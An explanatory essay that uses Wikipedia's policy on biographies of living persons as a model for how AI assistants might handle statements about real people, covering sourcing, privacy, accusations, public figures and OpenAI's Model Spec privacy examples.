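# Wikipedia's rules on living people as a model for what AI assistants say about real individuals

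## Why Wikipedia wrote special rules for living people, and how assistants meet the same problem

Wikipedia, the free online encyclopedia written by volunteers, applies stricter rules to statements about living people than to the rest of its content. These rules form its "Biographies of living persons" policy, or the living-persons policy for short. AI assistants, which answer questions in conversation or above search results, now make statements about real people too, and some of these are false and damaging. Wikipedia's editors have worked on that problem for two decades, mostly in public, so their rules are an obvious candidate for assistants to adopt.

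A hoax about John Seigenthaler, a retired American journalist, brought the problem to wide notice. On May 26, 2005, an anonymous user created a short article about him on English Wikipedia. According to the article, he had for a time been suspected of direct involvement in the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy, though "nothing was ever proven", and had lived in the Soviet Union from 1971 to 1984. In *A false Wikipedia 'biography'*, a column for *USA Today*, Seigenthaler (2005) confirmed only one sentence of the article, which said that he had been Robert Kennedy's administrative assistant in the early 1960s. Three days after the article appeared, a volunteer corrected only the spelling of "early".

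Nobody changed the article again until September 23, when another user replaced the text with a biography copied from the website of a center Seigenthaler had founded. The Signpost's *Seigenthaler* (2005), a report in the newspaper Wikipedia's volunteers write about the project, describes what followed. Seigenthaler contacted Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's founder. Wales was unsure how to delete only some versions of a page, so he asked in a chat channel for someone to do it, and in early October a volunteer removed the false versions from the article's history. The article itself showed the false text for 120 days. Seigenthaler's figure of 132 days also includes the time it remained in the history. Answers.com and Reference.com, which copied Wikipedia's text automatically without checking it, continued to show the hoax for three more weeks.

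The writer turned out to be Brian Chase, a manager at a small delivery company in Nashville. He apologized in December 2005 and said he had meant the biography as a joke on a co-worker and had thought Wikipedia was a "gag" encyclopedia, Page reported in *Author apologizes for fake Wikipedia biography*.

Editors created the page that became the living-persons policy that same month. According to The Signpost's *News and notes* (2006), they started it "due to the Daniel Brandt situation", and the Seigenthaler affair then drove its use until they raised it from a guideline to a policy in July 2006, though later accounts, such as Techdirt's *Can An Open Encyclopedia Handle Disinformation?*, treat it as a response to the hoax. Brandt was a critic of Wikipedia who objected to having an article about himself. Editors debated deleting it 14 times before they merged it into related articles in June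 2007, as The Signpost's *Brandt merger* (2007) recounts. Seigenthaler complained that the article about him was false, while Brandt did not want an article at all. The policy may deal with privacy as well as accuracy because editors had both cases in mind.

### Who runs Wikipedia

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and the software keeps each page's earlier versions and the date of every change. In Masters of Scale's *How Wikipedia will survive AI*, the head of the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the site, said Wikipedia has hundreds of thousands of volunteers and is available in 330 languages. Some experienced volunteers serve as administrators, who, unlike ordinary editors, can delete a page, lock it against changes or block a user from editing.

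Most disagreements end in discussion among whichever editors take part. The hardest disputes over editors' conduct go to the Arbitration Committee, which Gardner, a former director of the Foundation, describes as experienced editors elected by the community to settle difficult issues. She was writing about one such dispute, over whether the article on Chelsea Manning should use the name Chelsea or Bradley. Editors were then considering sanctions against the two who had changed it to Chelsea.

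The Foundation itself rarely decides what an article contains, partly because of its size. In 2005 Wales spoke of a single paid employee and a budget of about a million dollars for the coming year, too little to pay for editing an encyclopedia. The volunteers also regard the content and its rules as theirs. When Danny Wool, a Foundation employee, proposed in 2006 that editors form a patrol for articles on living people and tighten the criteria for who gets one, he took care to call these "only suggestion[s]". American law, through Section 230, also shields a host from most liability for what its users post. The Foundation can still delete or blank a page in an emergency, when it sees legal trouble or a danger to someone, but it treats such steps as temporary.

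### What the policy asks of editors

Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy, as it stood in May 2024, covers any statement about a living person on any page, including drafts and the talk pages where editors argue. Editors presume that anyone born in the past 115 years is alive unless a reliable source has confirmed the death. A reliable source is a published one with editorial control and a reputation for checking facts. Contentious claims, those that someone has disputed or plausibly would dispute, need a citation to such a source. If the citation is missing or poor, editors must remove the claim without waiting for discussion, whether it is praise or an accusation. Whoever adds or restores a statement must justify it. Elsewhere on Wikipedia, an editor may tolerate a lopsided article in the expectation that somebody will improve it, but a biography of a living person must be fair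 at all times. Editors must also respect the subject's privacy, especially if the subject has not sought public attention. Administrators can block users who persistently break these rules.

In April 2009 the Wikimedia Foundation's board passed a resolution, *Biographies of living people* (2009), which Michael Snow announced on the Foundation's mailing list as unanimous. The trustees were concerned about Wikipedia's rank in search engines, since an employer or neighbor who looks a person up may well land on its article. They thought volunteers were coping reasonably well with vandalism and self-promotion, but were less confident about deliberate smears by persistent editors and about articles on marginally known people, which "tend to improve much more slowly over time, if at all." The board urged the projects in every language to adopt policies on living people, to weigh human dignity and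 privacy when adding or removing information, and to look into technical means of checking edits and reporting problems. It also asked volunteers to be patient and respectful with anyone who complained. Volunteers remained responsible for drafting the rules. The Signpost (2009) reported that the Foundation's volunteer coordinator, Cary Bass, began recruiting community members for a task force to recommend guidelines.

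Other wikis have adopted the policy, sometimes almost word for word. Golden's *Biographies of living persons are held to a higher standard*, the equivalent page of another online reference site, follows its structure and much of its phrasing, and adds that having no information is better than having false information. The Consumer Action Taskforce's *Living Persons Policy*, written for a consumer-protection wiki, openly adapts Wikipedia's text and even retains a sentence about what "is not Wikipedia's job". Its privacy rule is stricter than Wikipedia's and treats a person's age and family as never relevant. But its passage on legal complaints has a placeholder instead of a contact address, and requests to hide personal information go to any administrator "until an oversight team is established". A new site can copy the wording much faster than it can find people to carry it out, and an AI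 company that borrowed the policy would face the same problem.

### How an assistant comes to make a statement about a person

An AI assistant uses a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Its statements about people can come from three sources. It may draw on patterns learned in training, without using a source document. It may use retrieval, in which the system fetches web pages after the user asks a question and the model writes an answer from them. Or it may work from text the user provides, such as a complaint about a neighbor that the user wants summarized.

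A model working from patterns alone can produce a fabricated claim, often called a hallucination, which is a false statement that no source ever made. Nieman Lab (2024) described how Microsoft's Copilot blamed Martin Bernklau, a longtime court reporter, for crimes whose trials he had covered. His name had presumably appeared near those crimes in many articles, and the model wrongly linked him to them as the perpetrator. The same article offers a similar explanation for ChatGPT's false accusation of embezzlement against Mark Walters, an American radio host. A journalist had asked about a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. Walters had never worked for the foundation and had no part in the case, but his show had similar aims. This explanation is an inference, since nobody traced the error inside the model. If it is right, the training text may have contained no false sentence to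 correct, and Nieman Lab considers searching all of that text impractical anyway.

A model that retrieves sources can still misread them. Wang and Musser, in *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You’re a Criminal. Can You Sue?*, mention a search engine that used a model to summarize its results and merged a professor with a convicted terrorist of a similar name. A model can also repeat a falsehood from a source it retrieves. An assistant that fetched the Seigenthaler article in the summer of 2005 and summarized it accurately would have repeated the article's falsehoods, as Answers.com did, without fabricating anything.

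A real person can also appear in an assistant's answer when the user didn't ask about one. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) opens with something that happened to Reuben Binns, an Oxford academic. A website quoted him on robots and emotion in an article about whether an AI-generated Hagrid might replace the actor in future Harry Potter films. He had no memory of speaking to the site, and the article placed him at Cambridge. He concluded that a language model had probably made up the quotation to fill out the piece. In a more serious case, ChatGPT named Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as a guilty party in a bribery scandal in which he had been the whistleblower. These cases date from 2024 or earlier. They show how such errors arise, but not how often the models of late 2026 make them.

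### An article and an answer

A Wikipedia article is a single public page. Seigenthaler could read the same words as everyone else, and the page's history showed him when they were added, who had edited the page since, and the author's internet address. An assistant's false answer about a person appears on one user's screen, with no public history, and the person learns of it only if that user passes it on. Binns, for example, found out because a website had published the text.

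Answers also vary, because a model usually picks each word partly by chance and small changes in the question shift the odds. A subject who tries to reproduce a false claim may fail, even if a stranger gets it the next day. Binns and Edwards point out that a court order against the website in Binns's case would not prevent ChatGPT from generating the same words again for someone else. A volunteer deleted the Seigenthaler hoax from the page's history, which left only the copies on other sites to remove, but an assistant's claim is not stored as a text that someone can delete.

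Volunteers can follow changes to Wikipedia as they come in and undo a bad one within minutes. Binns and Edwards note that no person reviews a model's text as it is generated. But the Seigenthaler case shows that public visibility alone can do little to get errors corrected. Hardly any other article linked to his, and the one volunteer who read it fixed only a typing error. The trustees conceded in 2009 that articles on obscure people are neglected in this way. For a low-profile person, an article that nobody watches may be nearly as unsafe as an answer that nobody can see, at least until the person finds the article.

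Wikipedia can put the burden of proof on the editor who adds a claim because that editor is a person whom administrators can question or block. Chase, for example, could explain himself and apologize. When an assistant fabricates a claim, no such person has added it, so a rule for assistants would have to place the burden on the company or build it into the system.

AI companies have one advantage over Wikipedia because they can give a model the same instruction for every answer, while Wikipedia depends on volunteers who notice a problem and know the rule. Researchers already do something similar when they test models for fabrication by asking for biographies. The prompt in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) tells the model to include only facts it is confident are correct and to omit details it is uncertain about, which is similar to Wikipedia's rule on doubtful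 claims. However, a model may still be confident about a claim that is wrong.

Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, helps separate these differences because a model writes its text but the pages are public and fixed. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that the model rewrote Wikipedia's best articles most heavily, with a tilt toward biographies, politics, society and history. It also found many more citations to sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable or have blacklisted, including dozens to sites such as Infowars. In *Wikipedia, Ref-Working, and the Battle Over Reality* (DiResta, Wales and Patja, 2025), Renée DiResta, a researcher who studies online abuse, says the first half of her Grokipedia biography was very good and rich in detail from old interviews, but then it went "off the rails" into a section on controversies. A fixed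 public page lets subjects see what the model has written about them, but it doesn't provide editors who insist on good sources.

### Who has compared the two

In *It took me years to write it*, P.D. Magnus (2023), who has long studied Wikipedia as a source of knowledge, compared the alarm over generative AI with the alarm over Wikipedia fifteen years earlier. He thought the older panic had largely faded without anyone resolving it, which suggests that people might get used to AI's errors too. He also reported an objection from the computer scientist Jim Hendler, who had argued in a talk that spring that people did lower their guard, but Wikipedia also changed its culture and practices to meet some of the worries. Magnus added that ChatGPT has no culture or practices in the same way, and he left open whether engineers could refine the models enough to make up for that.

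Hendler's point is the best reason to study the living-persons policy as a model, though Magnus's own data complicate it a little. Magnus had just repeated a small study of how well Wikipedia corrects errors, and the results were surprisingly similar to those from fifteen years earlier, even though the community had changed. He called the methods crude, and the study tested error correction on Wikipedia in general, so the special rules for living people could still have worked even if general vigilance stayed much the same.

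Wikipedians have mostly thought about the opposite case, in which model-written text enters Wikipedia. According to Wikipedia's information page on large language models, such text may be an outright fabrication and may "libel living people". Wales told DiResta in the 2025 conversation that he did not want AI to produce Wikipedia content that goes directly to readers, because fabrication was still too common. He preferred to have it suggest changes, such as a replacement for a dead link, for a person to judge, whereas an assistant's answers go directly to the user without that review.

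Few people have explicitly proposed a living-persons policy for assistants, and nobody seems to have worked one out rule by rule. The online essay *Wiki AI* suggests that a community could run an AI much as volunteers run Wikipedia, perhaps down to its detailed arrangements for moderators, with users revising the instructions that steer the model. The closest proposal to a rule about individuals is in *ChatGPT has a sexual harassment problem*, an April 2023 post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre. The post warns that people would consult ChatGPT as they would an encyclopedia and fail to check the answer, and it proposes that OpenAI stop ChatGPT from answering questions about whether someone has been accused of sexual harassment. That would be blunter than Wikipedia's rule, under which editors report an accusation against a public figure if several reliable sources have documented it.

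## Which people and statements get extra protection

Wikipedia's editors report a well-documented accusation against a politician, but may leave the same accusation out if the person is unknown. To apply the living-persons policy, they have to decide whether a statement concerns a living person and how public that person is. An assistant that followed the policy would have to decide both for every person it mentions.

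### Pages, dates and groups

Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy, in its May 2024 wording, gives living people extra protection wherever they appear, including passing mentions in articles about someone else. It also covers photographs, lists, usernames and edit summaries, the short notes in which editors explain a change. Administrators should immediately block any username that contains a libel or somebody's private details, and hide it from the site's logs. In October 2013, in the dispute over Chelsea Manning's name, the Arbitration Committee confirmed that the policy covers article titles too. The main exception is what editors write about themselves on their own user pages.

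An editor who asks on a talk page whether to include an allegation may publish it in the question itself. To avoid this, the policy offers a model question that links to the source and mentions only that it contains serious allegations about the subject. An assistant would make the same mistake if it declined to repeat a rumor but described it in detail.

Editors presume that anyone born in the past 115 years is alive, and that anyone older is dead unless reliable sources show the person was alive within the past two years. If they don't know the birth date, they estimate it from dated events in the article. The policy can also apply for up to two years after a confirmed death, mainly to contentious material that affects relatives and friends, such as a possible suicide. An assistant could easily adopt these presumptions. It may miss deaths that happened after its training, but treating a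 dead person as living only makes it more careful than it needs to be.

Companies normally fall outside the policy. Groups of people are harder to decide, and editors judge them case by case. The smaller the group, the closer a harmful statement about it comes to a statement about its members, and with a very small group there may be no difference. For example, an accusation against "the owners" of a shop with two partners is an accusation against two people. The policy doesn't set a maximum size for a small group.

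### Public figures and low-profile people

Editors expect to find many reliable published sources on a public figure, and their job is to document what those sources contain. They include an allegation if it is noteworthy, relevant and well documented, even when it is damaging and the subject doesn't want it mentioned. They leave it out if they can't find several reliable third-party sources for it.

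The policy illustrates this with two invented cases. In one, an editor wants to write that "John Doe had a messy divorce from Jane Doe." The divorce stays out unless it is important to the article and reliable third-party sources have published it. If it meets both conditions, the editor drops "messy" and writes only that the two divorced. In the other case, a politician denies having had an affair, but several major newspapers publish the allegation and a public scandal follows. The article should then report the allegation, cite the newspapers and include the denial. The politician's prominence lets editors mention the scandal, but they still can't state that the affair took place.

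Editors must consider harm to the subject, but harm alone does not decide what an article includes. According to Wikipedia's essay on avoiding harm, editors considered "do no harm" as a principle while forming the policy, and rejected it. An editor who removed well-sourced criticism just because the subject objected would bias the article in the subject's favor. Public figures still keep some privacy. The essay distinguishes public information from private details that the mainstream media have not published and few people know, and articles should usually leave those details out.

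For people who are relatively unknown, editors include only what is relevant to the person's notability, which is Wikipedia's test for whether a topic merits its own article. The test depends mainly on significant coverage in reliable, independent sources. An article about a chemist known for one discovery would cover the discovery but probably not the chemist's divorce, even if a newspaper had reported it. The same restraint applies to people who are mentioned in articles but don't have their own. Editors take special care with anything that could damage an unknown person's reputation, partly because the law in many places protects such people more than it protects public figures. If somebody is known mainly as the victim of another person's actions, editors should cut back even well-sourced details that would prolong the victimization.

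The policy does not define a public figure, except as someone whom many sources can be expected to cover. Editors have to debate borderline cases, such as a school principal or a locally known musician.

### People known for one event or accused of a crime

Someone whom the news has covered heavily for a week can look like a public figure. Under the one-event rule, editors generally avoid a separate article about a living person when all three of these conditions hold:

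- All the reliable coverage of the person concerns one event.
- Apart from that event, the person is low-profile and will probably stay so.
- The event was not significant, or the person's role in it was minor or poorly documented.

When someone is known for only one event, editors usually describe them in the article on that event and redirect their name to it. A separate biography would give the event too much weight in the account of the person's life. John Hinckley Jr., who tried to assassinate Ronald Reagan, has his own article because the event was significant and his role in it was both substantial and well documented. To judge significance, editors look at how long reliable sources continue to cover the event, which they often can't know in the first few days.

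This concern is nearly as old as the policy. In 2006 Wales added a statement to Wikipedia's core rules that the site is not a newspaper, and especially not a tabloid, because he wanted editors to consider whether a subject would matter in the long term. The Wikimedia Foundation's 2009 resolution calls for dignity and privacy, especially in articles of passing or marginal interest, and no project's local rules may override it.

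A separate rule protects people accused of crimes. If a person is not a public figure and has not been convicted, editors of any article "must seriously consider not including" material that suggests the person has committed a crime or been accused of one. An arrest or investigation does not count as a conviction. Editors can still decide to include an accusation. When court rulings seem to conflict and neither overrules the other, the article should explain both. For example, O. J. Simpson was acquitted of murder in 1995, but a civil court later found him liable for the same two deaths.

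The rule also affects word choice. *When does Wikipedia say "murder"?*, a newsletter article, explains why editors use the title "Killing of Renée Good". Murder is a crime, so using that word in the title would imply that the person who killed Good was guilty of it. No court has convicted anyone over her death, and if none ever does, the title will stay as it is.

Wikipedia's *Topics to avoid*, an essay that still quoted the rule on accusations in August 2026, describes how that rule can conflict with Wikipedia's neutrality policy. If most of the reliable coverage of a little-known person mentions an accusation, the neutrality policy requires the person's article to give the accusation due weight, but the rule on accusations discourages editors from including it. Editors can avoid the conflict by not having an article about the person. An assistant can't avoid it as easily, because users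 can ask about anyone, and even a refusal may suggest that there is something to hide.

### Names, birth dates, addresses and labels

The policy protects some personal details even when they are true, because it requires more than publication by a reliable source.

An article may name a subject's close relatives and partners, past or present, if reliable sources do so and the names help readers understand the subject. Editors generally omit the names of children who aren't notable themselves. They also often omit a private individual's name if it has not circulated widely or has been deliberately concealed, as in some court cases, as long as readers lose little context. Editors give more weight to a name's appearance in a scholarly journal than to a brief mention in the news.

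Articles may give a living person's full birth date if reliable sources have published it widely or the subject evidently doesn't mind. If the subject complains or is borderline notable, editors give just the year. When reliable sources disagree about the date, editors list every version and note the discrepancy, and may not pick the most likely one. Articles should not contain a living person's postal address, email address or telephone number, though they can usually link to the person's own website.

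Editors may use a contentious label in an article's text only if reliable sources commonly describe the person that way. The rules for categories, the tags that group related articles, are stricter because a category name has no room for a qualification. Editors may not put living people in categories for racism, sexism or extremism. They may put someone in a category for criminals only if the crime is relevant to the person's notability, reliable third-party sources have reported it, and a court convicted the person in a ruling that was not overturned on appeal. They may use categories for religion or sexual orientation only if the person has publicly identified that way and the religion or orientation is relevant to their public life.

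The stricter treatment of categories may be useful for assistants. If a user asks for a list of extremists in a city, or for a yes-or-no answer about one person, the reply has about as little room for context as a category. A longer answer could explain who uses the label and why, as an article can.

### What OpenAI has published about real people

OpenAI's counterpart to these rules is in its Model Spec, a public document on how it wants its models to behave. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. The Model Spec is therefore easier to compare with Wikipedia's policy.

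In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) instructed the assistant to refuse requests for "private or sensitive information about people", even when the information is available online. Wikipedia also does not treat prior publication as sufficient reason to include a personal detail. What counts as private depends partly on context. For public figures, the assistant should be able to give information that is "generally public and unlikely to cause harm through disclosure", and it should cite sources for personal data when possible. OpenAI gave this rule its highest level of authority, so neither users nor developers who build on its models can turn it off.

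Three examples in the privacy section illustrate the rule. If a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email address, the assistant should give the office's details. If the user asks for the mayor's personal cell phone number, the assistant should decline, but it can offer to help through official channels if the user explains the purpose. If a user asks for a list of real estate agents in Plano, Texas, the assistant should supply names and contact information, and OpenAI counts a refusal on privacy grounds as a mistake. Wikipedia would leave such contact details out of an article about any of these people because an encyclopedia has little reason to serve as a directory, but people reasonably use an assistant to find them.

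In OpenAI's remaining example, a user who wants to propose a business partnership asks for the home addresses, Social Security numbers and credit card details of everyone at a company called Acme. The assistant should refuse and suggest a better way to make contact. In the reply OpenAI calls unacceptable, the assistant plans to collect employees' names from professional networking sites, guess their email addresses, send test messages to see which ones bounce, and look up their homes on a city property map. Several of these steps use public information, and the harm comes from combining it into a previously unpublished file on each employee. A Wikipedia volunteer could compile such files too, but an assistant could do it for a whole company very quickly.

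These examples are all about contact details and identity or payment numbers, whereas Wikipedia mostly uses its distinction between public figures and low-profile people to decide which damaging claims to repeat. The Model Spec's privacy section does not define a public figure, and it has no example about an accusation of crime, a person known for one event or the family of a celebrity. It is also unclear how the section applies to the politician's alleged affair. Newspapers have made the allegation public, but repeating it may well cause harm, so on a literal reading the assistant might have to stay silent. OpenAI probably doesn't intend that, since it treats needless refusals as errors elsewhere in the same section. Under Wikipedia's explicit policy, editors include the allegation along with the denial.

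OpenAI has since reorganized the Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization, so that models can use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. It announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz compared the new version with an earlier one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He noticed, however, that when OpenAI explains what its highest-level rules are for, it now puts more emphasis on the exposure of private personal information and less on physical harm, which he considered a change for the worse. The new version also adds guidance on how a model should use what it knows about a user, including that it should not give away private information.

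Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The privacy examples from 2025 have the same weakness. Hardly anyone needs guidance on whether to share a stranger's credit card number. A question about a shopkeeper whose arrest made the local news ten years ago is much harder, and Wikipedia's rules at least give editors a starting point for answering it.

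### Working out who the person is

The users in the Model Spec's privacy examples ask about a city's mayor, a town's real estate agents and a company's staff, but never about someone by name. Real users often type a name and little else, and many people share names. Wikipedia's editors can distinguish people who share a name once, in public, and give each notable one a separate article, but an assistant has to work out who the user means each time, sometimes from a few words.

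An assistant that mistakes one person for another may also apply the wrong level of protection. Suppose a user asks about an accountant who has the same name as a senator. The assistant might attribute the senator's well-documented scandal to the accountant, applying the standard for a public figure to a private person. The search engine that merged a professor with a convicted terrorist made this kind of error. Conversely, an assistant might withhold a senator's public record because it mistook the senator for a private citizen.

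An assistant, unlike an encyclopedia article, can ask the user which person they mean. According to Mowshowitz, the updated Model Spec tells the model to cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous question if it can, and to seek clarification as needed. He does not connect this general guidance to names, but applying it to a shared name would produce something like Wikipedia's lists of people who share a name. The accountant would be protected as long as the assistant kept the entries separate.

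Even when the assistant has the right person, it has to judge how public they are. Counting search results would fail for people caught up in a single event, who may have hundreds of articles about them from the same week. Wikipedia's editors look at whether the coverage lasts and whether the person is likely to remain low-profile. They can discuss this for days and change their minds later, while an assistant decides within seconds and may decide differently for the next user. Its training data may also be out of date, for instance if a private citizen has since won an election.

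The one-event rule concerns whether an article should exist, so it has no exact equivalent for an assistant, but the usual remedy carries over. If a user asks about someone known for one event, the assistant can describe the event and the person's part in it without assembling an account of the rest of their life.

The rule on accusations would carry over less well, because it was written for accusations that someone has made. Nobody had accused Martin Bernklau, a court reporter, of the crimes he covered, but Copilot blamed him for them. A requirement to find a conviction before linking a private person to a crime could still have protected him, but only if Copilot had looked for the conviction in a reliable source.

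### Private people in a user's own affairs

People also ask assistants for help dealing with private individuals they know. A tenant may want to write to a landlord who has kept a deposit, or a parent may need to answer a former partner's message about custody. The landlord and the former partner are probably not notable in Wikipedia's sense, so an assistant that included only what was relevant to their notability could not help.

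Wikipedia's rule about disputes would cause even more trouble if applied to AI assistants. Under the policy, editors who are in a significant dispute with someone should not edit that person's biography, because people who continued their quarrels on Wikipedia have harmed the subjects and the site. A tenant who asks an assistant for help against a landlord is almost by definition in a dispute, so the rule would deny help to the people with the best reason to ask for it.

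Wikipedia publishes to strangers, whereas the tenant already knows the landlord and most of the facts. OpenAI relied on a similar argument in the 2025 Model Spec when it made an exception for text that users supply. An assistant may translate, summarize or correct such text even if it contains sensitive personal data, since the user already has it and the added risk is minimal. The user has to provide the text itself, not just a link, and the assistant may not add restricted material of its own or fill in missing parts.

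Under this exception, the tenant can paste in a letter that shows the landlord's home address and ask for a summary. If the letter has no address and the tenant asks the assistant to find one, the general privacy rule applies. The tenant may have a good reason, such as a plan to sue. The assistant could respond as in the exchange about the mayor's cell phone, by asking about the purpose and pointing to an official channel.

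OpenAI also gives an example in which a user complains of hating a colleague who types slowly. The assistant should sympathize with the frustration but not mock the colleague. This default is weaker than the privacy rule because the user can lift it by explicitly asking for harsh treatment of someone, provided the request breaks no other rule. OpenAI's example of such a request is a professor who wants the assistant to make fun of him. That seems harmless because the professor is the user, but a user who asks for mockery of a colleague is waiving a protection that exists for the colleague. Wikipedia, by comparison, gives its editors wide freedom only in what they claim about themselves.

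In some cases a user can't lift the protection. OpenAI's rule against targeted political manipulation has the same top level of authority as the privacy rule. One example under the manipulation rule is a request for a letter that exploits a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. The assistant should refuse, though it can offer a persuasive letter that isn't aimed at the neighbor. The neighbor gets this protection because the letter is political. The example doesn't cover a user who wants to exploit the same insecurities in a quarrel over a fence.

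An assistant that helps with a dispute also hears only one side. Wikipedia's editors add a subject's denial to an allegation, but the assistant usually can't learn how the landlord would respond. This matters little if the tenant only wants to understand a lease. But if the tenant posts the assistant's text as an online review, it becomes a public accusation against a low-profile person, with no source except the tenant's word. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the company's rules for its users, state that they don't replace a user's legal and ethical obligations, which leaves much of the responsibility with the tenant. Wikipedia's restraint about low-profile people makes more sense when the text will be published, but the assistant often can't tell whether the user plans to do that.

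## What counts as a good enough source

After deciding how much protection a person gets, editors judge the evidence for each claim. Suppose an editor wants to add that Maria Roe, an invented member of a city council, took money from a property developer. Under Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy, the claim has to pass several tests. The policy doesn't number them, but editors can apply them roughly in the order below.

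### The tests for one claim

An editor starts by asking whether anyone has challenged the claim or is likely to. Nobody would dispute that Roe sits on the council, so that sentence may not need a citation, but the claim about the payment does. Every quotation needs a citation too, even if it is harmless. Editors don't have to cite everything because volunteers can't footnote every clause in millions of articles.

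The citation has to be inline, meaning attached to the sentence itself and not just included in a reading list at the end of the article, so that readers can check the payment against a particular source. That source must make the claim itself. If one newspaper reports that the developer paid a consulting firm, and another reports that Roe's brother owns the firm, an editor may not combine these reports to say that Roe took the developer's money. The accusation would be the editor's own, because neither newspaper made it.

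The source also needs a publisher with editorial control. A newspaper risks its reputation and money when it prints an accusation, so its staff have a reason to check it first and correct it afterwards. A newspaper's blog can be acceptable if its writers are professionals and the newspaper has full control over it, but readers' comments never are. Because edited publications also print gossip, Wikipedia's editors ask whether the source presents the claim as true, and they are wary of anonymous sources and of vague wording that hides who is making the accusation.

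If only tabloids have reported the payment, editors leave it out. The policy's reasoning is that a claim worth including will also have appeared in a better source. That won't always be true on the day a story breaks, but an encyclopedia doesn't have to cover the story that day.

### Why a genuine court record is not enough

Suppose the developer's former business partner sues him and describes the payment to Roe in the complaint. Editors may not cite the complaint for a statement about Roe, even though it is genuine and anyone can read it at the courthouse. The ban covers trial transcripts, other court records and public documents in general.

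A complaint shows only that somebody made the accusation. The partner may withdraw it, or a judge may dismiss the case, and the original document will look the same. Even a final judgment can be hard for a layperson to interpret, and a higher court may overturn it. The Maria Roe in the file may also be a different Maria Roe. An editor who works straight from the file skips the checks a newspaper can make. A reporter who covers the case can call her lawyer, confirm who she is and find out how the case ended, and the newspaper then decides whether the matter is important enough to print.

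Privacy is another reason for the ban. The policy rules out public records that include details such as birth dates, home values, traffic citations, vehicle registrations and addresses. A traffic citation in a county database does little harm until someone copies it into an article that is the top search result for a person's name.

Once a reliable secondary source has discussed a document, editors may sometimes cite the document alongside it. They treat mugshots with similar caution, because a mugshot can imply a charge or conviction. To use one, they need a top-quality source that links the photograph to the specific incident. The drawback of these rules is that if a court did convict Roe and no reporter noticed, Wikipedia leaves the conviction out.

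### What people publish about themselves

Editors may never use a self-published source, such as a personal blog or a social media post, for material about a living person unless that person wrote or published it. They can therefore cite Roe's own website, on five conditions:

- The material is not unduly self-serving.
- It makes no claims about other people.
- It makes no claims about events that don't directly relate to her.
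- Nobody has reasonable grounds to doubt that it is authentic.
- The article does not rely mainly on such material.

Roe's website could support a sentence about where she went to school. It could not support her claim that the developer bribes everyone, because that claim is about someone else. Authenticity matters because impostors open accounts in other people's names, but a post from a verified account such as "today is my 50th birthday" may be good enough for a birth date. The last condition rules out an article that an editor has assembled from Roe's press releases, because the article would still be publicity even if each sentence met the other four conditions.

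### Several sources, or one source copied

A council member may well be a public figure, so the claim about the payment also needs the several third-party sources that editors require for such allegations. An informant with a grudge may mislead one newspaper but is less likely to fool several that each do their own reporting. Five newspapers that reprint the same news agency report add little evidence beyond the report itself, so the number of citations matters less than where each publication got its information.

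Sometimes a news report that seems to confirm a Wikipedia claim was itself based on Wikipedia. In this circular reporting, a journalist copies a claim from an article, and an editor then cites the journalist as evidence for it. This happened on German Wikipedia in February 2009, as Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg was about to become economics minister. An anonymous user added "Wilhelm" to his many given names. The tabloid *Bild* printed the extra name on its front page, and other outlets, including Spiegel Online, repeated it. When Wikipedia's editors questioned the name, someone cited Spiegel Online to support it. The extra name was harmless, but an invented arrest could have spread in the same way, and an editor who only counted news outlets would have found enough to support it.

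Editors can sometimes detect circular sourcing by checking a page's history. If a claim appeared on Wikipedia before it appeared in a newspaper, the newspaper may have copied it. An assistant's invention is harder to trace. For example, the quotation attributed to Reuben Binns, which was probably invented, appeared on an ordinary website, where another assistant could retrieve it and cite it as something he said.

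### The list of rated sources

Wikipedia's editors used to argue repeatedly about the same publications. Since 2018 they have recorded the outcomes in the perennial sources list. In September 2021 it covered 356 web domains, with five ratings: generally reliable, no consensus, generally unreliable, deprecated and blacklisted. The first three depend on context, since a site may be poor on politics and adequate on something else. Editors should generally avoid the 36 deprecated and 18 blacklisted domains.

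Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, measured how sourcing changed on English Wikipedia between 2010 and 2020. They followed 20,000 random articles and the 10,000 most viewed, and calculated two scores for each version of an article:

- Reference need is the share of sentences requiring a citation that don't have one. A machine-learning classifier decides which sentences require one. An article with 50 such sentences, 30 of them cited, scores 40%.
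- Reference risk is the share of an article's citations that point to deprecated or blacklisted sources.

Reference need fell by about 20 percentage points over the decade, until more than 60% of the sentences that required a citation had one. Reference risk stayed below 1% throughout. The list seems to have helped. After editors deprecated or blacklisted a source, the median lifespan of citations to it fell by more than two thirds. The share of articles citing at least one of the 54 banned domains fell from 0.95% to 0.17%, while the share citing sites on a large outside list of misleading news sources stayed at 0.65%. Editors apparently removed citations to the sites they had discussed but left citations to many others.

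The study doesn't separate living people from dead ones, but it reports on biographies, which make up around 30% of articles. These generally had plenty of citations but were among the topics with the highest reference risk. That is an awkward result for a policy that demands better sources for living people, though the policy may still have helped, since nobody knows how these articles would look without it. The banned domains also include Last.fm, a music site, and Crunchbase, a directory of companies, which editors might use for musicians and executives. None of the ten most viewed articles in any topic cited a banned source, so the risk is mainly in articles about people few readers look up.

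Critics object that the ratings favor one side of politics. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, has called on editors to abolish their blacklists of sources. In *Polarization and Reliability of News Sources in Wikipedia*, Yang and Colavizza (2022) found that the news outlets editors cite lean liberal on average. They scored outlets from −2 (very liberal) to 2 (very conservative) by the politics of their Facebook followers, then matched the scores to 4.9 million citations in English Wikipedia as of May 2020. The average was −0.51. The lean appeared across topics, and differences in the outlets' factual reliability did not explain it. But the politics of an outlet's followers are only an indirect guide to its reporting. The study also looked at everything editors cited, so it can't show that the ratings caused the lean.

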